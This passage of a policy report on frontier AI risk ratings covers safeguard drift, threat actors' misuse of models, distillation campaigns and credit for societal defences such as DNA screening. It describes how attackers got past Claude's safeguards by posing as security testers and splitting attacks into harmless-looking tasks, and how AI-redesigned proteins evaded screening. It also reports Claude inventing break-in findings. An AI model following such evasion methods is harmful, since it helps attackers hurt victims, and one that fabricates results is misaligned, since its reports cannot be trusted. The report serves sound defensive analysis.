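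A better test of restraint would be whether a developer keeps expensive safeguards after an equally capable, unprotected model appears. Records of why OpenAI resumed training would also help. Its pauses are good evidence of restraint if it waited for new controls to pass their tests, but much weaker evidence if it resumed because a competitor had released a stronger model.

### Remedies against drift

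A fixed-date baseline is the most direct protection against the gradual route, because it makes the total of many small increases visible. The baseline becomes harder to use over time. Companies retire old closed models, so somebody has to preserve the models of 2023 for comparison. Test subjects who haven't picked up skills from newer AI will also become difficult to find. And the baseline affects only the rating, so a company can still cut its safeguards after admitting that the risk is high.

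A floor under safeguards deals with the sudden route. It has to be an absolute level, such as blocking 90% of attacks by outside testers, because a floor that depends on other companies' standards can fall when theirs do. If the other four developers in the earlier example had kept to a 90% floor, 24% of dangerous requests would have got through after the first company's cut, instead of 76%. The drawback is that a company must sometimes keep filters that most attackers can avoid.

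A company that sets its own minimum standards can also lower them, so public notice of changes matters. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. The August version of its policy said only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for the change, and recommend that companies publish a log of their revisions with reasons. Anthropic's long explanation of version 3 of its policy shows that companies can do this.

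Without such a log, even specialists can lose track of what each version says. Stelling and colleagues write that version 2 of Google DeepMind's framework had no provision for comparing risk with competitors, but Williams and colleagues date the idea to that version, and the Frontier Model Forum quotes the relevant passages. The Forum's quotations also show that the provision later changed. Version 2 let Google DeepMind adjust its security if its model was no more capable than widely available models that had not demonstrably contributed to severe risks. Version 3 refers instead to publicly available models with weaker security and drops the condition about severe risks.

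Announcing that safeguards have been reduced could encourage competitors to do the same, since players in the experiment took more risks after seeing an opponent do so. Secret reductions would probably be worse, because nobody could assess their combined effect. A company could reduce the risk of imitation by stating what would make it restore the safeguards, because competitors would then be less likely to treat the lower level as the new standard.

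An expiry date would make this more than a statement of intent. A reduction might lapse after 90 days unless the company showed again that the rival's model was still available and unprotected. This suits closed rivals best. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so renewal could become a formality. Even then, the company would have to recheck how capable the rival's model is, and could not automatically apply the reduction to its own next model.

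Outside confirmation would help most with the facts about a rival. AISI and CAISI already test open-weight models soon after release, and could confirm how capable a model is and how easily users can remove its refusals. No accepted test exists for whether weaker safeguards would increase total risk, so an outside body could only examine the company's reasoning on that question. It would need the power to say no, as supervisors had when banks wanted to use their own risk models. If it could also inspect unreleased models, competitors would learn sooner when one of them had broken an agreement to slow down, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, how quickly they learn can determine whether mutual restraint lasts.

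## Reading threat actor activity

A developer that wants to relax its safeguards because of a rival's model should also check whether hostile groups are becoming more or less active. Analysts usually divide a threat into intent, skill and resources, and opportunity. An attack needs all three, since a skilled group that means no harm is not a threat, and a hostile group can do little without a useful model or a vulnerable target. In the five-factor formula for misuse risk, intent mainly affects N, the number of actors who try. Skill and resources affect p, the actors' chance of success. Opportunity also affects p, and depends on access to models and on the safeguards and defences in place.

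| Part of the threat | What a developer may be able to observe | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Requests to the model, choice of victims, talk on criminal forums | Attackers pose as security staff, and forum users boast |
| Skill and resources | Quality of tools, size of the group, money, equipment | A model can supply skill that its user lacks |
| Opportunity | Stolen or resold accounts, the models that groups choose, attempts to steal or copy a model | A stolen customer account can look like ordinary use |

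Attackers have good reason to hide their intent. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes hackers who told Gemini to act as a network security expert and help them check a device such as a router for flaws. Real security researchers ask for the same kind of help, so it is seldom possible to tell from a request alone what the person wants.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) argues that the skill shown in an attack now reveals less about who was behind it. An activist with stolen account keys, several criminals and a state spy each used Claude to attack many victims, in campaigns that would have required a team of specialists a year earlier.

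Opportunity is easier to observe because attackers have to pay for the best models and can be banned from using them. *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google's analysts consider the cost of premium models and computing power one of the main barriers for attackers. Some attackers avoid this cost by pooling accounts, abusing free trials or stealing keys from paying customers. In one case from Anthropic's report, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Attackers who make this effort presumably still find closed models better than the free alternatives.

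Much less is public about attempts to steal a model's weights. Financial Express' *Google report warns of AI-powered cyberattacks becoming more autonomous* (2026) says attackers are going after companies' proprietary models, source code and research, but does not give the number of attempts or successes. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described frontier models as highly resilient to direct attack and found that hackers were targeting the software connected to them instead.

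### Describing attackers before they act

An open-weight developer can't respond to misuse after release, so it has to decide beforehand which attackers to plan for. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes describing attackers by six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
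|---|---|---|
| Technical skill with AI | Uses ordinary chat interfaces | Makes breakthroughs in the field |
| Prior knowledge of the weapon or attack | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 people or more |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Less than a day | More than six months |

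One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised microbiology graduate who works alone, can use a university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and spends one to six months planning. Another is a gang of five criminals with at least $50,000 who want to be paid within a week. Both might count as "moderately capable", but they need different help from a model. The graduate knows the science and needs help with planning, so a developer should test whether the model helps with planning when the user has doctoral training. The gang needs the model to fill gaps in its knowledge.

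Few developers describe threat actors this specifically. Zhang compared the policies of twelve companies in April 2026. Magic describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing, while others refer only to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors. Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA describe no actors. If two companies assume different attackers, their findings on uplift are not comparable, even if they ran the same test.

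The tiers for money also show which attackers are most common. Zhang cites a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. But the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent the equivalent of about $69 million on making sarin. A developer would have to plan for both typical and rich attackers to cover the most common plots and the worst ones.

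The taxonomy covers what attackers can do, not how many want to do it or who has the chance, so it can't supply N. The tiers are also hard to apply consistently. Zhang puts the microbiologist in the second tier for AI skill, which means running one's own models, but describes someone with little experience beyond consumer chat services, which fits the first tier. The difference matters because someone in the second tier could switch to a private copy of an open-weight model, where no developer would notice.

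### The GTG-1002 campaign

The best-documented case of a state group using a model to attack is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code, a programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Its operators got past Claude's training by claiming to work for security firms testing their clients' defences. They also split the attack into small tasks that each looked legitimate.

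Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source security programs, so other groups could build something similar.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its claims. The campaign is good evidence that a capable state group wanted to use a closed American model and could get past its safeguards for a while. It is weaker evidence of uplift, because Anthropic does not estimate how many of the break-ins the group would have managed without Claude.

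Outsiders cannot examine the logs behind these figures. AI CERTs reports that some unnamed researchers urge caution because there has been little independent validation. The National (2026) quotes a user of X who made a similar complaint about Anthropic's September 2026 report. The objection is reasonable, although these sources for it are weak. Anthropic also sees only what happens on its own models, so its suggestion that attackers use other companies' models in the same way is an inference.

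### What changed in 2026

Anthropic says that by September 2026 the method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware, and rebuilt it until the products no longer could. Microsoft had described the same delivery method in July, which supports Anthropic's account of the operation but not of what Claude contributed to it.

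The report covers nine months and seven kinds of harm, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and says they are not typical, so the cases show what some attackers can do but not how common such attacks are.

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) comes closer to measuring the trend. It analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account from 0 to 100 based on the threat posed by its user, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

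The most dangerous users differed from the others mainly in what they asked the model to do. Most of the 832 users wanted help with preparations such as writing malware. Only 54 used the model to move between computers inside a victim's network, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28), so a developer that watches only highly skilled users would miss many dangerous ones.

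Guru and colleagues add the parts of their score, whereas the five-factor formula multiplies its factors. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so a beginner who accidentally produced a working computer worm would score zero for lack of intent. Investigators deciding which accounts to look at first would not want to miss that person. Adding is therefore better for finding cases, but the total doesn't estimate how likely or how harmful an attack would be, and a developer should not treat it as such an estimate in a risk rating.

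Google's evidence is useful because it comes partly from investigating victims' networks, not only from its own model's logs. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. It believed they had developed the exploit with AI, the first such case it had identified. It based this judgement on the code's style, including textbook explanations and an invented severity score. It did not think the criminals had used Gemini, so Google's model logs alone would probably not have revealed the case. The criminals had planned to attack many targets, but Google's discovery may have stopped them.

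In its report of 8 September, Google's group said it had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous systems against real targets, according to Help Net Security. Ten weeks later, the group reported a system called exploit_agent, which found flaws and attacked them without human involvement. Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) calls this the group's first such finding. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* adds that Google did not claim full autonomy at every stage of an attack, and that automated tools can leave recognisable traces. Most of the attackers' techniques were not new. In Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*, Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, says attackers still go after known, unpatched flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale.

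Anthropic and Google also have a commercial interest in how people read these reports. Both sell AI and argue that defenders need it, and Google introduced a security product in response to its November findings. This doesn't make the cases false, but a developer should give more weight to those that an incident responder or a competitor has confirmed.

### Campaigns to copy a model

Some of the largest hostile operations against AI developers aim to copy their models through distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models, but most forbid competitors from distilling them.

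Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. All three mainly targeted Claude's reasoning, coding or tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

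Anthropic says it identified the three companies with high confidence from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same activity. It has not published the underlying data. It also competes with these companies and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips, so the claim that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models needs independent evidence. In September Anthropic accused Moonshot and DeepSeek again, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026).

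Google has seen similar attempts. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* reports that Google tracked more than 100,000 prompts designed to expose Gemini's reasoning. The copying attempts that Google blocked in 2025 came from private companies and researchers around the world, not state hacking groups.

A distillation campaign affects risk by bringing forward the date on which a less protected model reaches parity, especially if the copier publishes its weights. It does not directly show that anybody plans a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much sooner parity will arrive. DeepSeek accounted for about 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, but it asked Claude to grade answers and write out its reasoning. A small amount of such material could be more useful to a copier than a great deal of ordinary conversation.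 A developer that detects a campaign should test the copier's next model as soon as it is released.

### Why counts mislead

The number of cases that a developer detects depends on more than the number of attackers:

detections = hostile actors × share using the developer's model × chance of detecting each

With invented figures, the same change in detections can have opposite causes.

| Situation | Hostile actors | Share using the model | Chance of detection | Detections |
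|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 100 | 80% | 25% | 20 |
| Detection improves | 100 | 80% | 50% | 40 |
| The threat shrinks | 75 | 80% | 25% | 15 |
| The threat grows, but many actors switch models | 150 | 40% | 25% | 15 |

In both of the last two rows, detections fall from 20 to 15, but the number of hostile actors falls by a quarter in one and rises by half in the other. The developer can't tell from its own records which has happened.

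Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33% to 56%. They also left out banned accounts whose activity they could not describe in enough detail, so their sample may not represent all banned accounts, let alone undetected ones. Their figures can't support their statement that the number of attackers using AI is growing, because they show how the mix of accounts changed, not the number of attackers. The next comparison will be even harder because Anthropic has since adjusted its detection systems to catch the highest-risk users, which would raise their share of the bans even if nothing else changed.

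The number of accounts banned also doesn't show how many actors were involved. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and banning them all would look like a surge in misuse even though a single business ran them. A single group may also use several companies' models. Help Net Security describes Chinese-linked spies whose software could send each request to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's Codex, so each company might see only a harmless-looking part of the work.

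Some discoveries depend on attackers' mistakes. Google found exploit_agent on a server that its operators had left exposed to the internet, and found a collection of more than 23,800 stolen passwords and keys the same way. More careful groups are less likely to appear in such reports.

The most serious gap is displacement, in which attackers move to open-weight models that they run on their own computers. The developer of such a model gets no logs, can't ban anyone and may never learn of an attack. Attackers should have more reason to switch as open-weight models get closer to the frontier and developers of closed models improve their filters. A company could then report as a success that misuse of its model had fallen by half, when the attackers had only moved elsewhere.

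Incident responders can still look for displacement by recording which models they find on attackers' servers and in malware. Developers can compare their ban figures, since a fall at one company and a rise at another suggests a switch. If the price of stolen access to closed models falls sharply while AI-assisted attacks continue, criminals are probably finding what they need elsewhere. None of these methods gives a reliable count, but they can show that a fall in bans does not mean a fall in misuse.

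### How little a quiet quarter proves

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a capable hostile group is using its model this quarter. If there is such a group, the company's monitoring has a 20% chance of catching it. If there is none, the monitoring still has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. The quarter passes without a detection. Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability in light of the evidence, then says

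P(group, given no detection) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.24 / 0.905 = 27%

The developer should still think there is a 27% chance that a group is using its model, hardly less than before. If the monitoring had raised an alarm, the probability would have more than doubled to 63%. The table repeats the calculation for better monitoring.

| Chance of catching a group that is there | Probability after a quiet quarter | Probability after an alarm |
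|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 63% |
| 50% | 18% | 81% |
| 90% | 4% | 89% |

With the weakest monitoring, it would take thirteen consecutive quiet quarters to bring the probability below 5%. Even this is optimistic, because the calculation treats each quarter as an independent chance to catch the group. If the group has found a kind of account that the monitoring never checks, even ten quiet years should not lower the probability.

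Anthropic's September report found no misuse of its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos class, apart from one case of distillation. Anthropic points to safeguards that limit the help Mythos gives hackers, and these may well have worked. But Anthropic had also restricted access to Mythos, which may have kept attackers out, and any group skilled enough to gain access might also be able to avoid detection. The absence of cases is only weak evidence for any one of these explanations.

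Google's September statement that it had not yet observed fully autonomous attacks shows how quickly such statements can go out of date. According to Khaama Press, the November report covers the third quarter of 2026, so exploit_agent may already have been running when Google published the September report. Google accurately described what it had seen, but a developer would have been wrong to treat its statement as evidence that nobody was automating attacks.

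A developer can better interpret a period with no detected campaigns if it measures how often it catches them. It could hire testers to run mock campaigns under false names, without warning the monitoring team, and count how many the team detects. If the team detects nine out of ten, a quarter with no detections is some evidence that few real campaigns took place. State hackers are probably harder to catch than hired testers, so the measured rate is an upper estimate.

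### The UK's terrorism threat levels

Governments also have to rate threats from a few secretive groups with little data. In the UK, the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, a body of experts from the intelligence agencies, the police and government departments, sets the national terrorism threat at one of five levels:

- **Low:** an attack is highly unlikely.
- **Moderate:** an attack is possible but not likely.
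- **Substantial:** an attack is likely.
- **Severe:** an attack is highly likely.
- **Critical:** an attack is highly likely in the near future.

To set a threat level, the analysts consider the available intelligence, what terrorists are capable of, what they intend and how soon they might act. The analysts don't use a formula or require a minimum number of plots. A threat level has no expiry date, and they can change it at any time.

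After a suicide bomber killed 22 people at Manchester Arena in May 2017, the centre raised the threat level from severe to critical because it reasonably feared that accomplices might be about to attack. It lowered the level to severe four days later, after the police had made a series of arrests. Those arrests were much better evidence of a reduced threat than a few quiet days would have been.

AI developers could copy several features of this system. Each level has a plain meaning, so an analyst has to defend a claim about likelihood instead of a score. Analysts weigh intent and capability together, and they can act on one good piece of intelligence without waiting for a trend. The level describes the threat, not the measures each airport or stadium must take. A developer that separated threat from response in the same way could admit that the threat had risen even when it had no new safeguard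 to offer.

The levels do not measure how bad an attack would be, so a knife attack and a bombing can both be rated "likely". This would be a serious omission for an AI developer. "Possible but not likely" might be tolerable for an attack on one company's network but alarming for the release of an engineered virus, so each risk area needs its own levels and responses.

The centre also has secret intelligence and sets the level independently of ministers. A developer relies mainly on its own logs, published reports and whatever governments choose to share, and it bears the cost of a higher rating. A government body could publish a shared threat level for AI misuse, which would reduce this conflict of interest and spare each company from guessing the level itself.

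### When an observation should change the rating

Since an alarm is usually much stronger evidence than the absence of one, a developer should need less evidence to raise a rating than to lower it. The responses below are suggestions, not an existing standard.

| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| Investigators confirm that the developer's model carried out most of an attack on real victims | Raise the cyber rating at once |
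| Someone has stolen the model's weights | Raise the rating at once in every misuse area where the model is dangerous |
| A known hostile group has a working way past the safeguards | Raise the rating at once, at least until the developer has fixed and retested them |
| A person with apparent intent and laboratory access seeks help with a biological weapon | Raise the biological rating at once and alert the authorities |
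| Attackers automate a new stage of an attack with any company's model | Review within days, and test whether the developer's own model can do the same |
| A competitor runs a large distillation campaign | Review the expected date of parity |
| Bans or forum discussions increase | Review, starting with changes in detection |
| Bans or forum discussions decrease | Review, starting with signs of displacement |

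GTG-1002 would have met the first condition. The discovery of exploit_agent would have called for a review, because it was unclear from the first accounts which models the system used or how much damage it had done. A review should not wait for the next quarterly meeting, because in 272 American terrorism cases that Zhang cites, about one group in five planned its attack within ten days.

A distillation campaign aimed at coding skills should raise the rating for biological weapons only once tests show that the copied model can do something dangerous that other unprotected models can't.

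To lower a rating, a developer needs evidence that the threat itself has shrunk. Arrests or the seizure of a group's servers would count if the police or an incident responder confirmed them. The developer would also have to show, through recent mock campaigns, that its detection still works, and that the remaining attackers have not moved to another model. Even then, the reduction should normally only undo an increase that the same group had caused. Arresting one ransomware gang reduces the number of people likely to attack hospitals, but it is not evidence of a smaller threat from spies or would-be poisoners.

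Displacement can never justify a lower threat rating, because the attackers are still active. At most it supports a claim about marginal risk, which the developer should record separately.

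## When society's defences may count towards a lower rating

Societal defences can reduce absolute risk, because they stop attacks whichever model the attacker used. If software makers repair flaws within days, DNA suppliers check their orders and hospitals notice outbreaks early, the same model will do less harm. A rival's unprotected model can reduce only a developer's marginal risk. The developer therefore has a better case for counting societal defences towards a lower rating than for counting the rival's model, as long as those defences work against the people who would misuse the developer's model.

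### The argument for counting defences

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lets the company consider "societal and institutional factors" that affect whether and how a hazard materialises. The company may weigh these factors in the same assessment where it compares a model with existing tools, so they can affect whether it rates the risk low, medium, high or critical. The difference between medium and high matters most, because a high rating calls for further review and stronger safeguards before release.

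These factors could also raise a rating, for example if health services were weak. But Microsoft doesn't specify which factors it counts, how it measures them or how much they can change the rating. It promises a new in-depth assessment after material changes to a released model's risk profile, but its examples all concern fine-tuning. It is unclear whether the loss of a defence would count as such a change.

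*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides the theory behind such a clause. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it, and distinguishes three ways to do this. For example, if a criminal sends deceptive emails to a company's staff, the company can make staff contact details harder to find (avoidance), train staff to recognise the emails (defence), or plant false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful (remedy). In the five-factor formula, avoidance lowers N or p, defence raises d, and remedy lowers H.

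Bernardi and colleagues think society will need to adapt because safeguards on models become less effective as more people can afford to train a capable model. They want society to measure whether each adaptation works, and they point out that society took decades to act on the dangers of smoking. They don't propose that developers lower their ratings in the meantime.

The policy researcher Helen Toner makes a similar argument about time in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She defines an adaptation buffer as the limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but attackers can't do it yet. The buffer ends when the capability becomes widely available, and it can begin before any model has the capability if tests give clear enough warning. If tests gave six months' warning and an open-weight model then took five months to catch up, defenders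 would have eleven months.

Toner proposes lengthening the buffer with better forecasts and modest delays to the spread of new capabilities. She doubts that anyone can restrict access indefinitely, because the cost of reproducing a given capability falls quickly. She also warns that the buffer may be too short, and is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI systems that escape human control. Defences should therefore count towards a lower rating mainly in a risk register's entries for misuse.

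### When 76% protection is worth almost nothing

Suppose DNA suppliers screen 80% of orders and catch 95% of the dangerous ones they screen. If people who want to make a biological weapon choose their suppliers at random, screening stops 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of their orders. A developer could then set d at 76% in the five-factor formula and cut its estimate of expected harm by about three quarters.

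The flaw is that these buyers can choose their supplier. Someone who knows of a supplier that doesn't screen has close to a 100% chance of getting the order through. If half of the buyers know of one and the other half have a 24% chance, the overall figure is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 24% = 62%.

Buyers who don't know which suppliers screen can keep trying. If each attempt is independent and a blocked order has no consequences, nearly all of them will succeed eventually. Now suppose there is a chance r that a blocked order leads investigators to the buyer before the next attempt. Then

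chance of eventual success = 0.24 / (1 − 0.76 × (1 − r))

With r at 50%, this is 0.24/0.62 = 39%, and with r at 100% it falls back to 24%. Reporting blocked orders to the police can therefore matter as much as blocking them.

IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* sets targets that take account of attackers' ability to choose their supplier. The targets are for more than 80% of companies to screen orders and customers, and for 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. The paper also calls for "strategic ambiguity", meaning that an attacker shouldn't easily be able to find out which suppliers might let an order through. Without that ambiguity, screening by 80% of companies would give little protection against a well-informed buyer.

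### Four tests for credit

A defence should pass four tests before a developer counts it towards a lower rating.

| Test | Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the defence protect every route that an attacker could realistically choose? | A survey of suppliers or systems, including the worst ones |
| Efficacy against an adaptive opponent | Does it still work when someone tries to get around it? | Attacks by skilled testers who can use the developer's model |
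| Persistence | Will it last as long as the rating depends on it? | Secure funding, binding rules and regular retests |
| Independent verification | Has someone with no stake in the result confirmed this? | Results from a public body or an outside laboratory |

A defence has to pass all four, because a good result on one can't make up for failure on another. In the example above, catching 95% of screened orders is of little use if the attacker can buy elsewhere.

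An AI developer could also cap the credit and let it expire, as Basel II did when insurance reduced a bank's operational risk capital.

The efficacy test has to include the developer's own model. A model that can find a careless supplier or disguise an order weakens the defence the developer wants to count, so last year's figure for d may be too high for this year's model. The developer must also avoid counting a defence twice. If its experts estimated p assuming that attackers have to get past DNA screening, p already includes the benefit of that screening.

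### DNA synthesis screening

Screening currently fails the coverage test. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that requires recipients of federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must check every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers and report flagged orders. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

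The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and takes full effect only in October 2027. Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worries that people could split an order into short pieces and spread them across suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many DNA-making machines already in laboratories fall outside the rules. Both spoke to *Science*, according to the Chinese news article *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026).

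Coverage abroad is no better. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk, which warns in *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* that customers could send their orders to more permissive countries. Britain had only guidance when The Straits Times reported, in *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*, that ministers were considering a law. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) is more hopeful that American rules will spread, because foreign suppliers want access to the American market. That would work best if the rules covered all American buyers, which two bills in Congress could ensure.

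Defences have to be tested against an opponent who adapts to them. In a blind test reported in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025), every screening program recognised more than 95% of the dangerous sequences. But those sequences came from a standard set based on current screening recommendations, and nobody had redesigned them to escape detection.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used freely available AI software to redesign proteins of concern so that they might still work but would look different to a screening program. According to heise online's *Study*, they made more than 75,000 variants and tested them on four screening programs. The existing programs could not detect the variants reliably. The researchers then helped to repair the programs.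 *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Khan and Thorat, 2026) puts detection after the repair at 97%.

A developer that had relied on the earlier kind of test would have greatly overestimated screening. The repaired programs are better, however, and so far they have held up fairly well. In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) cut 5,505 sequences into pieces. Two of the four programs did about as well on pieces of around 50 nucleotides as on whole sequences. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and the other raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. The test somewhat favoured the programs, because it included redesigned sequences only if at least three of the four had already recognised them whole.

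Wittmann and colleagues also cite laboratory work with harmless proteins, which suggests that it is difficult to use current design software to produce a protein that both works and goes undetected by the repaired programs. But they expect this type of screening to become less effective as the software improves. Its intended replacement, which would predict what a sequence does instead of comparing it with known dangerous ones, isn't ready for use.

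It is doubtful that DNA screening will remain effective even if the rules stay in place. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) say that screening only gene-length orders is already insufficient because of new ways to assemble genes from short pieces. They add that AI agents may get past many current procedures unless those procedures are improved further. They write for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that has made DNA screening one of its main causes, yet they consider the possibility of giving it a lower priority one day. The rules could also change, because the American policy is an executive decision that a later president can revise. The previous policy lasted only from 2024 until the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025.

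Independent verification of DNA screening is just beginning. Several of the researchers who tested the screening programs work for companies that sell the programs or DNA, so they know the programs well but aren't neutral. Khan and Thorat describe a more independent check: Esvelt's team placed disguised orders with the FBI's knowledge, and most suppliers filled them. An industry body replied that the system had worked as intended. Under the new policy, the standards agency NIST will test both screening programs and suppliers by trying to get past them, but NTI notes that this depends on funding.

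On this evidence, a developer shouldn't lower its biological rating because of DNA screening. Screening makes it harder for a careless amateur to order a known dangerous sequence from a participating supplier, but the model being rated might help that amateur be more careful. NIST's first results could justify limited credit if they are good and the rules by then cover private buyers.

Some other biological defences would pass the coverage test more easily. An attacker can avoid a supplier that screens DNA orders but can't switch to a population without vaccines or masks. Toner suggests investing in antivirals that work against many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. These reduce the harm whether the attacker bought DNA, stole a sample or obtained the pathogen another way. A vaccine against one virus is less reliable because the attacker can choose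 a different virus.

### Early access for software defenders

In cybersecurity, developers can help build the defences. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's Daybreak program also aims to give defenders strong hacking models. In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues recommended using the lead of frontier models in this way, arguing that it could favour defence if the best models repair flaws faster than widely available ones can exploit them.

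For a risk rating, the number of machines that such a program protects matters much more than the number of flaws it finds. Someone has to confirm each flaw, write a fix (a patch) and distribute it, and then the owner of every affected machine has to install it. Large software companies may confirm flaws and release patches quickly, but a small hospital with old equipment may take months to install them, and abandoned software may have nobody left to write them.

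Suppose, as an invented example, that open-weight models will catch up in five months and that a software maker needs two of those months to produce a patch. Owners then have three months to install it before parity. If the number of unprotected machines halves every month, 12.5% will still be unprotected at parity. If the number takes three months to halve, 50% will still be unprotected. The developer therefore needs data on how quickly owners of different kinds of system install patches, since attackers look for the systems that are patched slowly and an average would not show which those are.

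Even a high average rate of fixing flaws gives less protection than it seems to. If a company's network has ten serious flaws and each independently has a 90% chance of being fixed in time, the chance that all ten are fixed is about 35% (0.9^10). An attacker who can search the whole network may need only one unfixed flaw. Screening has the same weakness when a buyer can choose a supplier that doesn't screen orders.

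Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of a program to work out which flaw a patch repaired, then attack machines that still run the old version. Kimi K3's results on known browser flaws suggest that open-weight models can already help with this. A patch protects everyone who installs it, but it can temporarily increase the risk to those who are slow to do so.

An installed patch usually keeps working against the flaw it repairs, so in this respect software defences last longer than DNA screening. But new software brings new flaws, and the next model may find old ones that Mythos Preview missed. A developer should test whether these defences still hold by attacking the patched systems again with each new model.

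Verification is a particular concern because the developer may both run the access program and benefit from the lower rating, so a count of flaws from Anthropic or OpenAI would not be enough. Outside testers could use the best available open-weight model to try to break into a random sample of systems in hospitals, power companies and small businesses. If they succeeded much less often than a year earlier, despite having a better model, the developer would have good evidence for a lower cyber rating. It could limit the credit to the sectors tested.

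The access programs also create a risk, because a stolen account with fewer restrictions on hacking would be especially valuable to criminals. The developer has to subtract that risk from any benefit.

### Credit for defences that do not exist yet

The lag before open-weight parity is the part of the adaptation buffer that a developer can measure. A developer that lowers its rating before a defence is finished is forecasting that defenders will use this time well, and the rating should reflect the chance that the forecast is wrong.

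Suppose a type of attack would cause $100 million of damage in the year after parity without a new defence, but $20 million with it. A developer that assumes the defence will be ready estimates the damage at $20 million. If the defence has only a 60% chance of being ready, and would otherwise be unavailable for the whole year, the expected damage is 0.6 × $20 million + 0.4 × $100 million = $52 million.

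DNA screening is a real example of this mismatch. If an open-weight model gained a dangerous biological capability in May 2027, the American screening rules would still be five months from taking full effect. That date could also be delayed, since the White House issued the rules 15 months after its own deadline.

Acting on the forecast can also undermine it. During the buffer, the developer's safeguards help keep the new capability away from attackers. If the developer relaxes them because it expects defences to be ready in six months, attackers get the capability now and the buffer ends early.

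A closed developer can avoid this by making any change conditional. It might keep its hacking filters until outside testers confirm that the most important systems are patched, and restore the filters if a later test goes badly. An open-weight developer does not have this option, so it should count only the defences already in place when it publishes the weights.

### Would refusing credit discourage investment?

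If the tests were so strict that no defence ever lowered a rating, developers would have less reason to pay for vaccines or patches, and users would keep running into filters that no longer did much good. Bernardi and colleagues value adaptation partly because it would let people use and openly share AI capabilities that would otherwise be too dangerous. A rating that ignored a successful defence would also be too high.

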